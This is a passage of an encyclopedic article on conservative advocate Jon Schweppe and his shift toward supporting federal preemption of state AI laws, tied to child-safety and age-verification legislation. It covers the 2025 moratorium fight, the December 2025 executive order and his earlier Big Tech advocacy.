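# Jon Schweppe on federal preemption of state AI laws

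## Schweppe's career and the 2025 dispute over state AI laws

Jon Schweppe is an American conservative policy advocate and a senior advisor at the American Principles Project (APP), a social-conservative group that campaigns on family issues. He became known as a critic of large technology companies. He accepts that Congress should override state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), provided the federal law replacing them protects children. He set out this position in a March 2026 essay. The previous year, members of Congress had twice tried and failed to suspend state AI laws, and Schweppe had spent much of that year working for the federal government.

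Schweppe studied economics and finance at Augustana College and worked on several political campaigns, mainly in communications and policy, before he joined the American Principles Project (APP) in 2014. According to his APP biography, the magazine *The Washingtonian* named him among the influential people in policy in 2022 and 2023 for his work on "Big Tech". ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*, a page drawn from the disclosure form he filed on entering government, lists him as APP's policy director from December 2014 to March 2025. He was also managing partner of a consulting firm, 924 Strategies, from June 2021 to February 2025.

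In March 2025 Schweppe moved to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, as senior policy advisor to its chairman, Andrew Ferguson. He announced the appointment himself in a social media post on 9 March, according to MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025). He did not cut his ties with APP: the disclosure form records an unpaid leave of absence for as long as his federal employment lasted. Weingarten (2026), in *‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC*, reported on 10 February 2026 that he had left the agency to return to APP, where he is now a senior advisor. (Project 2025 was the Heritage Foundation's policy plan for the next conservative administration.)

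Robert George, a Princeton professor, and Frank Cannon, a political strategist, founded the American Principles Project (APP) in 2009. The best known of its wide-ranging early campaigns was a state-by-state fight against the Common Core education standards. After the 2016 election, the group narrowed its work to the family. Terry Schilling has been its president since 2020. In *Our Mission*, APP describes itself as the only national pro-family organization devoted mainly to campaigns and elections. It works to keep transgender athletes out of women's sports and to end medical transition for minors. It also wants to hold technology platforms liable for harm to children and to mandate age verification, in which a website, app store or AI service establishes whether a user is an adult.

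The American Principles Project (APP) has a mixed record on federal power. It presents the fight against Common Core as part of a wider resistance to centralizing power in Washington. Yet in December 2025, APP's *News & Press Releases* called two House bills that would restrict medical transition for minors nationwide "landmark." Given that record, APP could have taken either side in the dispute over whether Congress should overrule the states on AI.

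### What the moratorium would have done

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides a state rule that conflicts with it, or any state rule in a field that Congress has chosen to regulate alone. Congress can also name the state laws it is setting aside, which is called express preemption. The AI moratorium proposed in 2025 would have used express preemption to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a period of years, without creating federal rules to replace them.

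The House version of the moratorium would have lasted ten years from enactment. According to Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it covered state and local laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, which included software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. Laws of general application would have survived. A state could still have used its ordinary consumer protection statute against an AI company, because the statute treats AI and other products alike, but it could not have required impact assessments only from companies that use AI models. The text also exempted laws that remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it.

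The provision's exact scope was less clear because it never defined "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer expected litigation over its terms. They noted that courts might read it narrowly, since judges often presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it plainly means to.

That distinction mattered a good deal to groups concerned with children. The moratorium would probably have blocked the newer state rules for companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to hold a continuing personal or emotional relationship with their users, because those rules explicitly single out AI. A law requiring age verification on pornography sites, APP's oldest demand on technology, had a better chance of surviving because it need not mention AI.

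Supporters mainly argued that a start-up selling nationwide would have to track and obey a "patchwork" of differing AI laws across the fifty states, and that the cost would slow American companies in a race with China. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Most bills never become law, so this count overstates the burden companies faced. They also cited a precedent from the 1990s, when Congress barred certain state telecommunications rules and internet taxes without replacing them with federal ones, and they credit that restraint with the growth of the internet.

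Opponents replied that Congress had no general AI law, so a moratorium would leave new harms unaddressed for a decade. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune that blocking the states while Washington did nothing amounted to a decision to "prioritize innovation over everything else". Conservatives had other objections, several of which Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, collected in June. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin appealed to federalism, saying, "Let the states experiment." The lawyer and activist Mike Davis feared that a moratorium would threaten laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder for platforms to censor conservatives.

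### From the House bill to the 99–1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025. The full House passed it on 22 May as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The package moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by simple majority instead of the sixty votes it often takes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, so a plain ban on state laws was vulnerable to challenge.

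Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said a drafting loophole put all $42 billion in federal broadband funding at risk, a sum far harder for a state to refuse. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, and Cruz declared the issue "settled".

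Johnson, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky all opposed the provision. Most of the 47 Democrats were also against it, so a handful of Republican defections would be enough to remove it. Cruz's side responded with endorsements. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quoted Americans for Prosperity, the Club for Growth and the US Chamber of Commerce, among others. It also said the text would not affect technology-neutral state laws, including those on child online safety.

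On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and added child safety laws to the exemptions, but only for laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The next day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders that this condition would cancel out the exemption. They argued that a law responding to a harm done by AI burdens AI by design, and gave the example of the ELVIS Act in Blackburn's state, Tennessee, which protects artists against AI imitation of their name, image and likeness.

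The coalition's second objection is harder to answer because it concerns the sponsors' own goal of ending the patchwork of state AI laws. The coalition argued that the states would have only $500 million to share, so those that already had AI laws could decline the money and leave the patchwork in place.

Opposition grew within hours. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from the Democratic side, collected protests from children's advocates, unions and the National Conference of State Legislatures, and announced an amendment by Cantwell and Edward Markey to strike the whole provision. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 1 July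 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes as an abrupt reversal. The margin overstates the opposition, since senators who had backed the provision must have voted to strike it once it was lost.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in the autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. By 17 November House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding a preemption clause to it. Trump had made no direct public statement on the moratorium in the summer, when only Cruz spoke of presidential support. But on 18 November he called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and added that such a standard could protect children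 and prevent censorship.

The president's endorsement did not unite Republicans behind preemption. Duball reported in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected because they wanted states to keep protecting consumers in the absence of federal rules. Hawley suggested that industry lobbying was behind the renewed push. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the NDAA would not include preemption. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and unions for its removal. MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had lobbied against the measure.

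Trump turned to an executive order, a draft of which had leaked on 19 November. On 5 December, child safety groups sent him a letter, the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*. They granted that a patchwork of state laws might hold back innovation but objected to setting state protections aside before Congress had passed strong federal ones. In the conservative Daily Signal article *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*, Adams (2025) reported that Trump had nonetheless announced the order on 8 December, and that state laws protecting children online could come under threat. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

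The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* puts indirect pressure on states, since an executive order cannot repeal a state law. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The secretary of commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on that list lose access to part of their remaining broadband money. Two of the president's advisers must also draft a legislative recommendation for a national framework that preempts conflicting state laws.

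The order says that this recommendation must not propose preempting lawful state measures on child safety. That exemption applies only to the recommendation, and the sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain nothing similar. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as saying of child safety laws, "we're not pushing back on that". His spoken assurance does not bind courts or later officials, so a group with APP's priorities still had a strong reason to want the protection in a statute.

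### Schweppe and APP during the dispute

Schweppe was a federal employee for most of this period. He joined the FTC two months before the House committee approved the moratorium, and he had left by 10 February 2026. It is unclear whether he was still there when Trump signed the order, because Weingarten said he was at the agency "for much of 2025" but didn't say when he left.

The order gave Ferguson, Schweppe's superior, 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement also had to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The deadline fell in March 2026, after Schweppe had returned to APP. No public evidence connects him with the statement or with the drafting of the order.

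Schweppe also made no known public comment on the moratorium in 2025, whether in an article, an interview or a press quotation, though he may have posted about it on X without any outlet picking it up. The American Conservative's *Jon Schweppe* (2022), his author page at that magazine, lists nothing between an article on Kamala Harris and Big Tech and a piece of June 2026. Advisors to the head of an agency seldom argue in public over pending bills, so his silence is weak evidence of any view. However, the public evidence does not support describing him as a leader of the 2025 campaign against the moratorium.

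The American Principles Project (APP) itself kept a low profile. It did not sign the coalition letter of 30 June, although the Institute for Family Studies, another conservative group concerned with the family, did. It was not among the conservative critics whom Tech Oversight quoted or the supporters whom Cruz's committee quoted. On 3 July, two days after the Senate removed the moratorium, APP issued a release on the final passage of the One Big Beautiful Bill.

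The group's only known statement on the subject from 2025 is Schilling's "Federal AI Rules Must Include Child Safeguards", a response to Trump's call for uniform national rules. The American Principles Project dates it 9 November, nine days before the Truth Social post it seems to answer, so either the date is wrong or Schilling was replying to something Trump had said earlier. The title is a demand for protections within federal rules, which is different from leaving the matter to the states. Schweppe took a similar position four months later, but this statement is Schilling's, and Schweppe may still have been on leave from APP at the time. Schweppe's own earliest known verdict on the moratorium is in his March 2026 essay, where he called the argument for it "fairly sound".

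## His earlier case against large technology companies

Schweppe spent years writing about social media, search engines and online retail before he wrote at any length about AI. He argued that a handful of companies had gained too much control over what Americans read and buy, that they used that control against conservatives, and that they did little to keep pornography away from children. In 2020 he wanted to make these companies easier to sue. In 2021, with Democrats in power, he turned to antitrust law. After leaving the FTC, he asked Congress to give the agency more money.

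### Section 230 and the 2020 report

Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. According to Reason's *Google Supreme Court Case Tests Whether Tech Firms Are Liable*, its central sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts there. A platform generally cannot be held liable for hosting a defamatory letter, even though a magazine can be liable for printing the same letter. A second clause protects services that act in good faith when they remove material they find objectionable.

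In *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids* (2020), Craig Parshall and Schweppe described this immunity as half of a broken bargain. (Parshall is a civil liberties lawyer who co-wrote much of Schweppe's work on platforms.) In their account, Congress offered companies protection from lawsuits in return for cleaning up the internet and keeping it open to debate. The Supreme Court then struck down most of the act's limits on indecent material in *Reno v. ACLU*, and the companies kept the immunity without having to meet the duties that came with it.

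They proposed six changes to the law. The first three would apply to services of any size. A service would lose its immunity if it materially contributed to illegal conduct, knowingly permitted an adult's illicit contact with a child, or knowingly let indecent material reach children because it had no effective system for screening out users under 18.

The rest of the plan dealt with "market-dominant" platforms, which would keep their immunity only if their content moderation was reasonably consistent with the First Amendment rules that bind the government. Users could sue for damages if a dominant platform suppressed speech that the government could not lawfully censor. The FTC would assess whether a platform was dominant and whether its policies met the standard, and the Department of Justice would review and certify the result. Courts could admit these findings as evidence but would not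 have to follow them.

Suppose Facebook deleted a post criticizing a vaccine mandate and the user sued. Under current law, Facebook would invoke Section 230, and the court would usually dismiss the lawsuit. Under the proposal, the court would ask whether the First Amendment would have protected the post against government censorship. If so, Facebook could owe the user damages.

Parshall and Schweppe called this a "small-government approach" because it attached conditions to a benefit that companies could decline. That description suits the child safety provisions better than the speech provisions. Losing immunity only exposes a company to claims that already exist under other laws, and deleting a post is rarely illegal. The plan therefore needed a new federal right to sue, and it gave two federal agencies a role in judging how private companies moderate speech.

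The plan's two aims also conflict. The First Amendment protects much material that many parents would want removed, including pornography that is not legally obscene. A dominant platform that banned all nudity might fail the speech standard, even though the ban would protect children more thoroughly than age screening.

Parshall and Schweppe expected a constitutional challenge and argued that platforms are mainly conduits for other people's speech, with a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than newspapers. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) has since weakened that argument, because a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that choosing and ranking posts for a feed is a form of expression.

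The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that Section 230 removed legal incentives that had discouraged platforms from moderating content, and that weakening it would backfire. A company that can be sued over what it hosts has good reason to delete anything doubtful. Parshall and Schweppe tried to prevent this by letting users sue over deletions too, but that would expose the largest platforms to lawsuits whether they deleted content or kept it.

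In August 2020 the Federal Communications Commission was considering a Trump administration request to reinterpret Section 230 by regulation. Schweppe and Parshall (2020), in *American Principles Project Comment on the NTIA Petition for Rulemaking*, supported the effort because they thought Congress was unlikely to pass legislation soon. They complained that courts read the first clause of Section 230 so broadly that the "good faith" condition in the second meant almost nothing.

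Their comment included an APP poll of ten states. In each state, 78 to 84 percent of respondents wanted the law to require distributors of online pornography to verify users' ages, and 56 to 64 percent opposed letting large technology companies "censor" constitutionally protected speech. Both questions used wording favorable to APP, but age verification was clearly the more popular demand.

### The 2020 election and the turn to antitrust

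The 2020 presidential election hardened Schweppe's view of the platforms. In *Big Tech vs. Democracy*, Parshall and Schweppe (2022) claimed that Facebook, Twitter and Google had delivered the presidency to Joe Biden. They noted that about 44,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had decided the result, and that Facebook and Twitter had restricted a New York Post story about Biden's son Hunter shortly before the vote. They also cited a poll for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as media bias. In that poll, 9.4 percent of Biden voters in seven swing states said they would not have voted for him had they known of the story.

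This evidence does not establish their claim. The poll asked people to guess how they would have behaved, and voters could have missed the story for reasons unrelated to the platforms. The margins were close enough that a small effect could have changed the result, but that does not mean the platforms had such an effect.

Schweppe had already concluded that the companies' moderation was dangerous because of their size. In November 2021 he proposed antitrust legislation as a remedy in *Time to Trust Bust Big Tech*, published in The American Conservative. He reasoned that Democrats would block any change to Section 230 that protected conservative speech, so Republicans could not pass one until at least 2025. But concentrated corporate power worried both parties, and the House Judiciary Committee had approved six antitrust bills that June. He endorsed all six, along with a seventh bill on payments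 to news publishers.

| Bill | What it would do, in Schweppe's account |
|---|---|
| State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act | Give states more control over where courts hear their antitrust cases |
| Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act | Raise fees on the largest mergers, lower them on smaller ones, and fund enforcement |
| American Choice and Innovation Online Act | Stop dominant platforms from favoring their own products |
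| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Make dominant companies prove that an acquisition would not harm competition |
| ACCESS Act | Let users take their data to a competing service |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Break up companies whose lines of business create conflicts of interest |
| Journalism Competition and Preservation Act | Let publishers bargain with platforms for payment |

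The harm Schweppe described in this article was partly economic. He wrote that small businesses depend on Amazon to reach customers, while Amazon can use their sales data to compete with them or bury their products in its search results. He blamed market dominance for both this and censorship, arguing that if twenty companies each owned a version of Facebook, no single company's moderation policy would matter much.

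More competition might not reduce censorship. Schweppe acknowledged that people stay on a social network because their friends are there, which makes it hard for rivals to grow. New competitors might also adopt similar moderation rules if advertisers wanted them. In their 2022 report, he and Parshall conceded that traditional antitrust enforcement alone probably could not protect the free flow of election information, because it usually focuses on prices and product availability.

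Many conservatives rejected the antitrust strategy. In the Heritage Foundation report *Five Conservative Principles to Apply Against Weaponized Antitrust*, Bakst and Beaumont-Smith (2021) warned that broader antitrust law could give the far left its most powerful tool for remaking the economy. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, mocked the strategy's Republican supporters in *Khanservatives Are Wrong About Big Tech* (2024). "Khanservatives" refers to Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden and brought several cases against large technology companies.

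Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, argues in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* that concentrated economic power is as dangerous as concentrated political power, which is close to Schweppe's view. In June 2026 lawmakers from both parties reintroduced the bill against self-preferencing. In *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither*, Nicastro (2026) replied that the bill would undermine both innovation and choice.

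### Algorithms, donors and two early passages on AI

In February 2023 Schweppe and Parshall wrote about liability again in *Google v. Section 230*, an article in The American Conservative. The Supreme Court had just heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015. The family argued that YouTube's algorithms had recommended the group's recruitment videos. A federal appeals court had ruled for Google, calling the algorithms "neutral tools."

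Schweppe and Parshall disputed that neutrality. They argued that algorithms carry the biases of the people who write them, and that a company as large as Google can use its algorithms to influence voters. They blamed the courts' broad reading of Section 230 for shielding this power, and asked Congress to impose stricter liability only on the largest companies.

Schweppe and Parshall supported their argument with an exchange at the hearing. Asked whether lawsuits over defamatory posts would make Google collapse, the company's lawyer replied that other websites might fail because they were smaller. Schweppe and Parshall inferred that the largest companies could survive liability. That is plausible, but a company that can afford lawsuits may still remove more speech to avoid them. The Supreme Court decided the case that May without ruling on Section 230, much as the two had predicted.

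The article contains Schweppe's first known published comment on AI. He and Parshall wrote that AI systems reproduce their programmers' political biases, and cited a New York Post report that ChatGPT had refused to write about the Hunter Biden story in that newspaper's style. When the Post asked about bias, ChatGPT produced a sentence saying that some of its training texts might lean left. Schweppe and Parshall treated this as a confession of its programmers' bias. But the sentence was about the training texts, and a chatbot's output about its own training is weak evidence anyway.

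Schweppe mentioned AI again in *Would Harris Be in Hock to Big Tech?*, published in The American Conservative in July 2024, during Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. He feared that wealthy donors would buy weaker antitrust enforcement. He listed $842,212 in career contributions to Harris from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $575,043 from Microsoft. He also wrote that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had reportedly made a $7 million donation conditional on Harris dismissing Khan. Schweppe wanted Khan's enforcement campaign to continue, and presented Donald Trump and J.D. Vance as more likely to confront the companies.

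There was little evidence of an explicit bargain. The Nation (2024) cited a Reuters report that Hoffman and another donor, Barry Diller, had said in interviews that they hoped Harris would replace Khan. Such public statements put pressure on a candidate but do not prove a deal. Harris's campaign said there had been "no policy discussions" about replacing Khan. After Trump won, he made Ferguson chairman in Khan's place, and Schweppe went to work for Ferguson.

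In this article's passage on AI, Schweppe criticized Harris's work on AI policy as vice president. He said she had focused on fairness and bias in algorithms, made AI "more woke," and done nothing to advance innovation or help the United States win its AI race with China. A year later, supporters of the AI moratorium also appealed to competition with China. Neither of his early passages on AI mentions state AI laws, chatbots' effects on children, or preemption.

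### The case for a larger FTC

After returning to APP, Schweppe published *Fund the FTC* (2026) in his newsletter, *Populist Solutions*. He wrote that a House subcommittee had chosen to keep the agency's funding at $384 million for fiscal year 2027, which he called too low. He reprinted a letter of 13 March in which APP and allied conservatives asked for $575 million. Schilling and Paul Dupont, APP's policy director, signed for the group. Schweppe did not sign, but he endorsed the request and warmly praised Ferguson, his former boss.

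The letter's main argument is that enforcement returns more money than it costs. Its leading example is the FTC's 2025 settlement with Amazon, which the agency had accused of enrolling customers in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The penalty alone was more than twice the $425.7 million budget listed for fiscal 2025 in the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*.

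The argument looks much weaker without the Amazon case. The letter gives dollar amounts for four other cases, against Walmart, Instacart, the property manager Greystar and Disney. Those amounts total $194 million, less than half of the agency's 2025 budget. The Amazon case also began in June 2023 under Khan, so it is weak evidence of what extra money in 2027 would produce.

The FTC costs taxpayers less than its full budget because companies pay fees when they notify the government of large mergers. The Department of Justice expects the FTC's share of those fees to reach about $286 million in fiscal 2027, which would cover three-quarters of the current budget but only half of a $575 million budget. A larger appropriation would not itself raise the fees, so taxpayers would pay for most of the increase.

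Dollar returns are also a poor measure of the work APP values most. The letter describes protecting children and families as perhaps more important than the large settlements, yet its example on children's privacy, the Disney case, brought in only $10 million. Ferguson gave a more direct reason for a larger budget when he told MLex (2026) that the agency faced expensive lawsuits and needed more economists, lawyers and paralegals. He was asking for $426.7 million, about $148 million less than APP wanted.

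### Federal power and the states

All of this work reflects Schweppe's distrust of concentrated corporate power. Protecting children is central to the 2020 report and comes up again in the 2026 letter, but not in the three magazine articles, which are about speech, competition and political influence. Nearly all the remedies he proposed were federal: a new condition on immunity, a right to sue, stronger antitrust law and a bigger enforcement agency. His populism therefore does not by itself imply support for states' rights.

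He did support some state action against the companies. The venue bill he backed in 2021 would have helped state attorneys general, 48 of whom had asked Congress for it. In *Big Tech vs. Democracy*, he and Parshall urged states to pass their own laws against the platforms. They praised a Florida statute that barred the largest social networks from removing candidates for state or local office and let citizens sue for damages. Federal judges had already blocked that law and a similar one in Texas, and APP filed a brief supporting the Texas law.

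Mike Davis later feared that an AI moratorium would threaten state laws like these, so Schweppe had a practical reason to care what a preemption law covered. But he and Parshall presented the state laws as one part of an "all-of-the-above approach", alongside a long list of demands on Congress, and never argued that regulating technology companies was rightfully the states' job.

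## Why he backed a federal standard in 2026, and on what conditions

On 20 March 2026 the White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of proposals for federal legislation. Schweppe endorsed it on social media the same day. He gave his reasons soon after in an essay for *Populist Solutions*, which APP republished.

### The argument for a trade

Schweppe began with the failed moratorium and granted its supporters three points. He agreed that the United States has a national interest in winning the AI race against China, that conservatives do not want to hand control of the technology to "left-wing whack jobs in California", and that even if California restrained itself, a patchwork of fifty state regimes would overwhelm new companies with compliance costs.

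He stated these points without much argument. His point about costs fits his older hostility to dominant companies, since a large firm can absorb legal expenses that would put a small rival out of business. His point about California is partisan and holds only while Republicans have a say in Washington, because a law that moves AI rules from the states to Congress also lets a future Democratic Congress impose California's preferences on the whole country.

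Schweppe saw the moratorium's flaw as political. Voters want some regulation of AI, he wrote, especially to protect children, and the moratorium offered them none. He did not argue that states should be the ones to regulate AI, or name a state law he wanted to save. He therefore proposed a trade in which the states lose some of their power over AI and Congress enacts protections for children.

Some of the industry's allies had reached the same conclusion. Nathan Leamer, executive director of the pro-industry group Build American AI, told The Daily Signal that only child safety provisions would persuade child safety advocates to support preemption. He called the provisions "smart politics" as well as good policy.

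Schweppe already wanted much of what he asked for in the trade before the framework existed. In *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year* (2026), published on 4 March, he urged Congress to pass two age verification bills on their own merits and did not mention AI or preemption. Sixteen days later the White House, which badly wanted a preemption law, gave him a chance to pursue them as part of one. He called it a "historic opportunity" that could do more for children online in one year than a decade of policy work had done.

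### What the White House proposed for children

CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework followed from Trump's executive order of December 2025. The framework is not binding, and Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as recommendations for Congress to consider. Its four pages cover seven subjects, starting with children and ending with preemption.

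Schweppe quoted the section on children in full. In it the White House asked Congress to:

- give parents tools to manage their children's privacy settings, screen time, accounts and exposure to content;
- require "age assurance" for AI services that minors are likely to use, with a parent's attestation as one acceptable method;
- make those services adopt features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm;
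- confirm that existing child privacy rules apply to AI, including limits on using children's data for training and targeted advertising;
- avoid ambiguous standards for content and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation;
- leave states free to enforce their "generally applicable" laws protecting children.

Schweppe read the second item as a promise of "a federal age verification law". That reading is generous, because under an attestation rule a parent could state a child's age and the company might never check it. The item also concerns AI services, whereas the bills he wanted concern pornography sites and app stores. As evidence that the White House shared his reading, he noted that Leamer and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had both reposted his message of support, which mentioned age verification. The reposts were friendly signals but did not commit anyone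 to a bill. Schweppe acknowledged that negotiators were still working out the substance.

The last item determines which laws the states would keep. A state ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers images whether they come from a camera or an AI model, and the White House gave this example. A state law requiring companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide applies only to AI, so the exemption would not cover it. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* criticizes the framework for this reason. Such a law might still survive if Congress preempted only what the White House called "cumbersome" state laws, but its survival would not be guaranteed.

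Trump's December order had been more protective because it exempted state child safety measures whether or not they were generally applicable. Schweppe did not object to the narrower wording. He wrote that some of the language might be open to quibbles, but that he would not raise any.

### The two age verification bills

Schweppe wrote that groups like APP would continue to support the framework as long as it addressed chatbots and included provisions similar to those in the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act, two bills that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had recently approved.

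The SCREEN Act would require websites with adult content to verify every user's age and keep minors away from pornography. A site could check ages itself or hire another company to do it. According to Schweppe, neither could keep identifying information longer than the check required. The bill follows laws that 25 states had already passed, and he considered its constitutionality settled because the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

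Experience in the states suggests that such laws change what companies do. The Daily Wire's *Where Americans Stand On Forcing Age Checks For Porn Sites* cites a Politico report that Pornhub's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after the state began requiring age checks. The site later withdrew from other states that adopted similar laws. Neither fact shows how many minors stopped watching pornography, since users can move to sites that ignore the law. A federal statute would at least stop companies from complying in some states while serving users of any age in the others.

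The App Store Accountability Act would require Apple, Google and other app store operators to verify their users' ages and to get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app. According to a summary from the office of Senator Lee, the bill's Senate sponsor, apps would also need accurate age ratings, and stores could not retain, share or sell data on users' age categories. Each store would certify its compliance to the FTC every year, and parents could report violations to the agency. Representative John James of Michigan, the House sponsor, compares app stores to corner shops, which must keep adult products from minors.

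Four states had passed versions of this bill by March 2026. Schweppe conceded that it would probably face a constitutional challenge and that nobody knew how the Supreme Court would rule. He thought it could survive because it applies to all apps regardless of their content. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, mainly to laws that target speech because of its content. He suggested that judges might treat the bill as an issue of contract law and parental rights instead.

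Critics also object to the cost and the loss of privacy. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, warns that app store laws could expose minors' personal information and burden small developers. The burden on developers is an awkward point for Schweppe, who favored preemption partly because compliance costs hurt new firms. He could answer that one federal rule would cost developers less than many different state ones. On privacy, he replied that people already unlock their phones with facial scans and that companies already use purchase data to target advertising. That shows the public is somewhat inconsistent about privacy, but it does not make more data collection harmless. He also pointed to the limits on keeping the data, which is a better answer, and said APP would happily endorse a national privacy law.

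Both bills began as state laws. Schweppe could ask Congress for a tested model of age verification because Louisiana, Texas, Utah and other states had acted while Congress did not. A law that stopped states from regulating AI would make it harder for them to develop similar models for chatbots. He left open whether the federal age rules should allow stricter state laws or displace them.

### The chatbot condition

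Neither bill deals much with AI. The App Store Accountability Act would cover a chatbot that a child downloads as an app, but not one the child opens in a web browser. Once a parent had consented to the download, the bill would not govern what the chatbot wrote. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Interested Parties Memo PPI App Store Age Verification Survey* (2025) similarly criticizes app store laws in general for relying on a one-time check when children need continuous protection.

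The protection against AI itself therefore had to come from Schweppe's third condition, which was much vaguer than the others. On chatbots, he asked for "some level of empowerment for parents and protection for kids", a description that almost any chatbot provision would meet. He named no bill and did not say which products the rules should cover, what they should forbid, or who should enforce them.

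He became more specific in April 2026, when he endorsed a bill by Ted Cruz, the senator who had led the 2025 campaign for the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), Schweppe cited "horrific chatbot stories in the news" and said APP had heard from victims and their families. He said the bill would create guardrails to help parents direct what their children do online, and urged Congress to pass it as soon as possible.

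According to other supporters quoted in the same document, the CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent for a minor to open an account and would make companies offer family accounts with protective settings on by default. The bill would limit how long a child spends with a chatbot and how much information the system stores about the child, restrict the use of minors' data, and commission federal research on chatbots' effects. The FTC and state attorneys general would both enforce it, so states would keep a role under a federal rule.

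Other proposals went further. According to the Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GUARD Act would bar minors from using companion chatbots, require every chatbot user to verify their identity, and expose companies to criminal penalties. Blackburn, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, also proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

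The CHATBOT Act lets a parent allow a child to use the product, while under the GUARD Act Congress makes that decision for every family. The American Principles Project (APP) supported both bills. In its statement *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026), Terry Schilling welcomed the stricter bill at the end of April. Schweppe himself has made no known public comment on whether Congress should ban companion chatbots for minors, but his own endorsement and his usual emphasis on empowering parents fit the consent model better.

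The FTC opened an inquiry into AI chatbots and children in 2025. Schweppe worked there for many months that year, but no public evidence connects him with the inquiry. The agency used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without first accusing them of breaking the law. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* listed the results as still to come in 2026.

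### What the polls measured

Schweppe's case rests heavily on public opinion. He cited two sets of figures, and he had a connection to the sponsors of both.

The first came from the polling firm OnMessage, which found that 81 percent of likely voters wanted guardrails on AI and 10 percent thought companies should innovate without restrictions. The Alliance for Better Future, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced the result in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). APP has a seat on the Alliance's policy council. Schweppe named the pollster but not the sponsor. Respondents chose between safeguards for consumers and children and no restrictions at all, which most people would find an easy choice.

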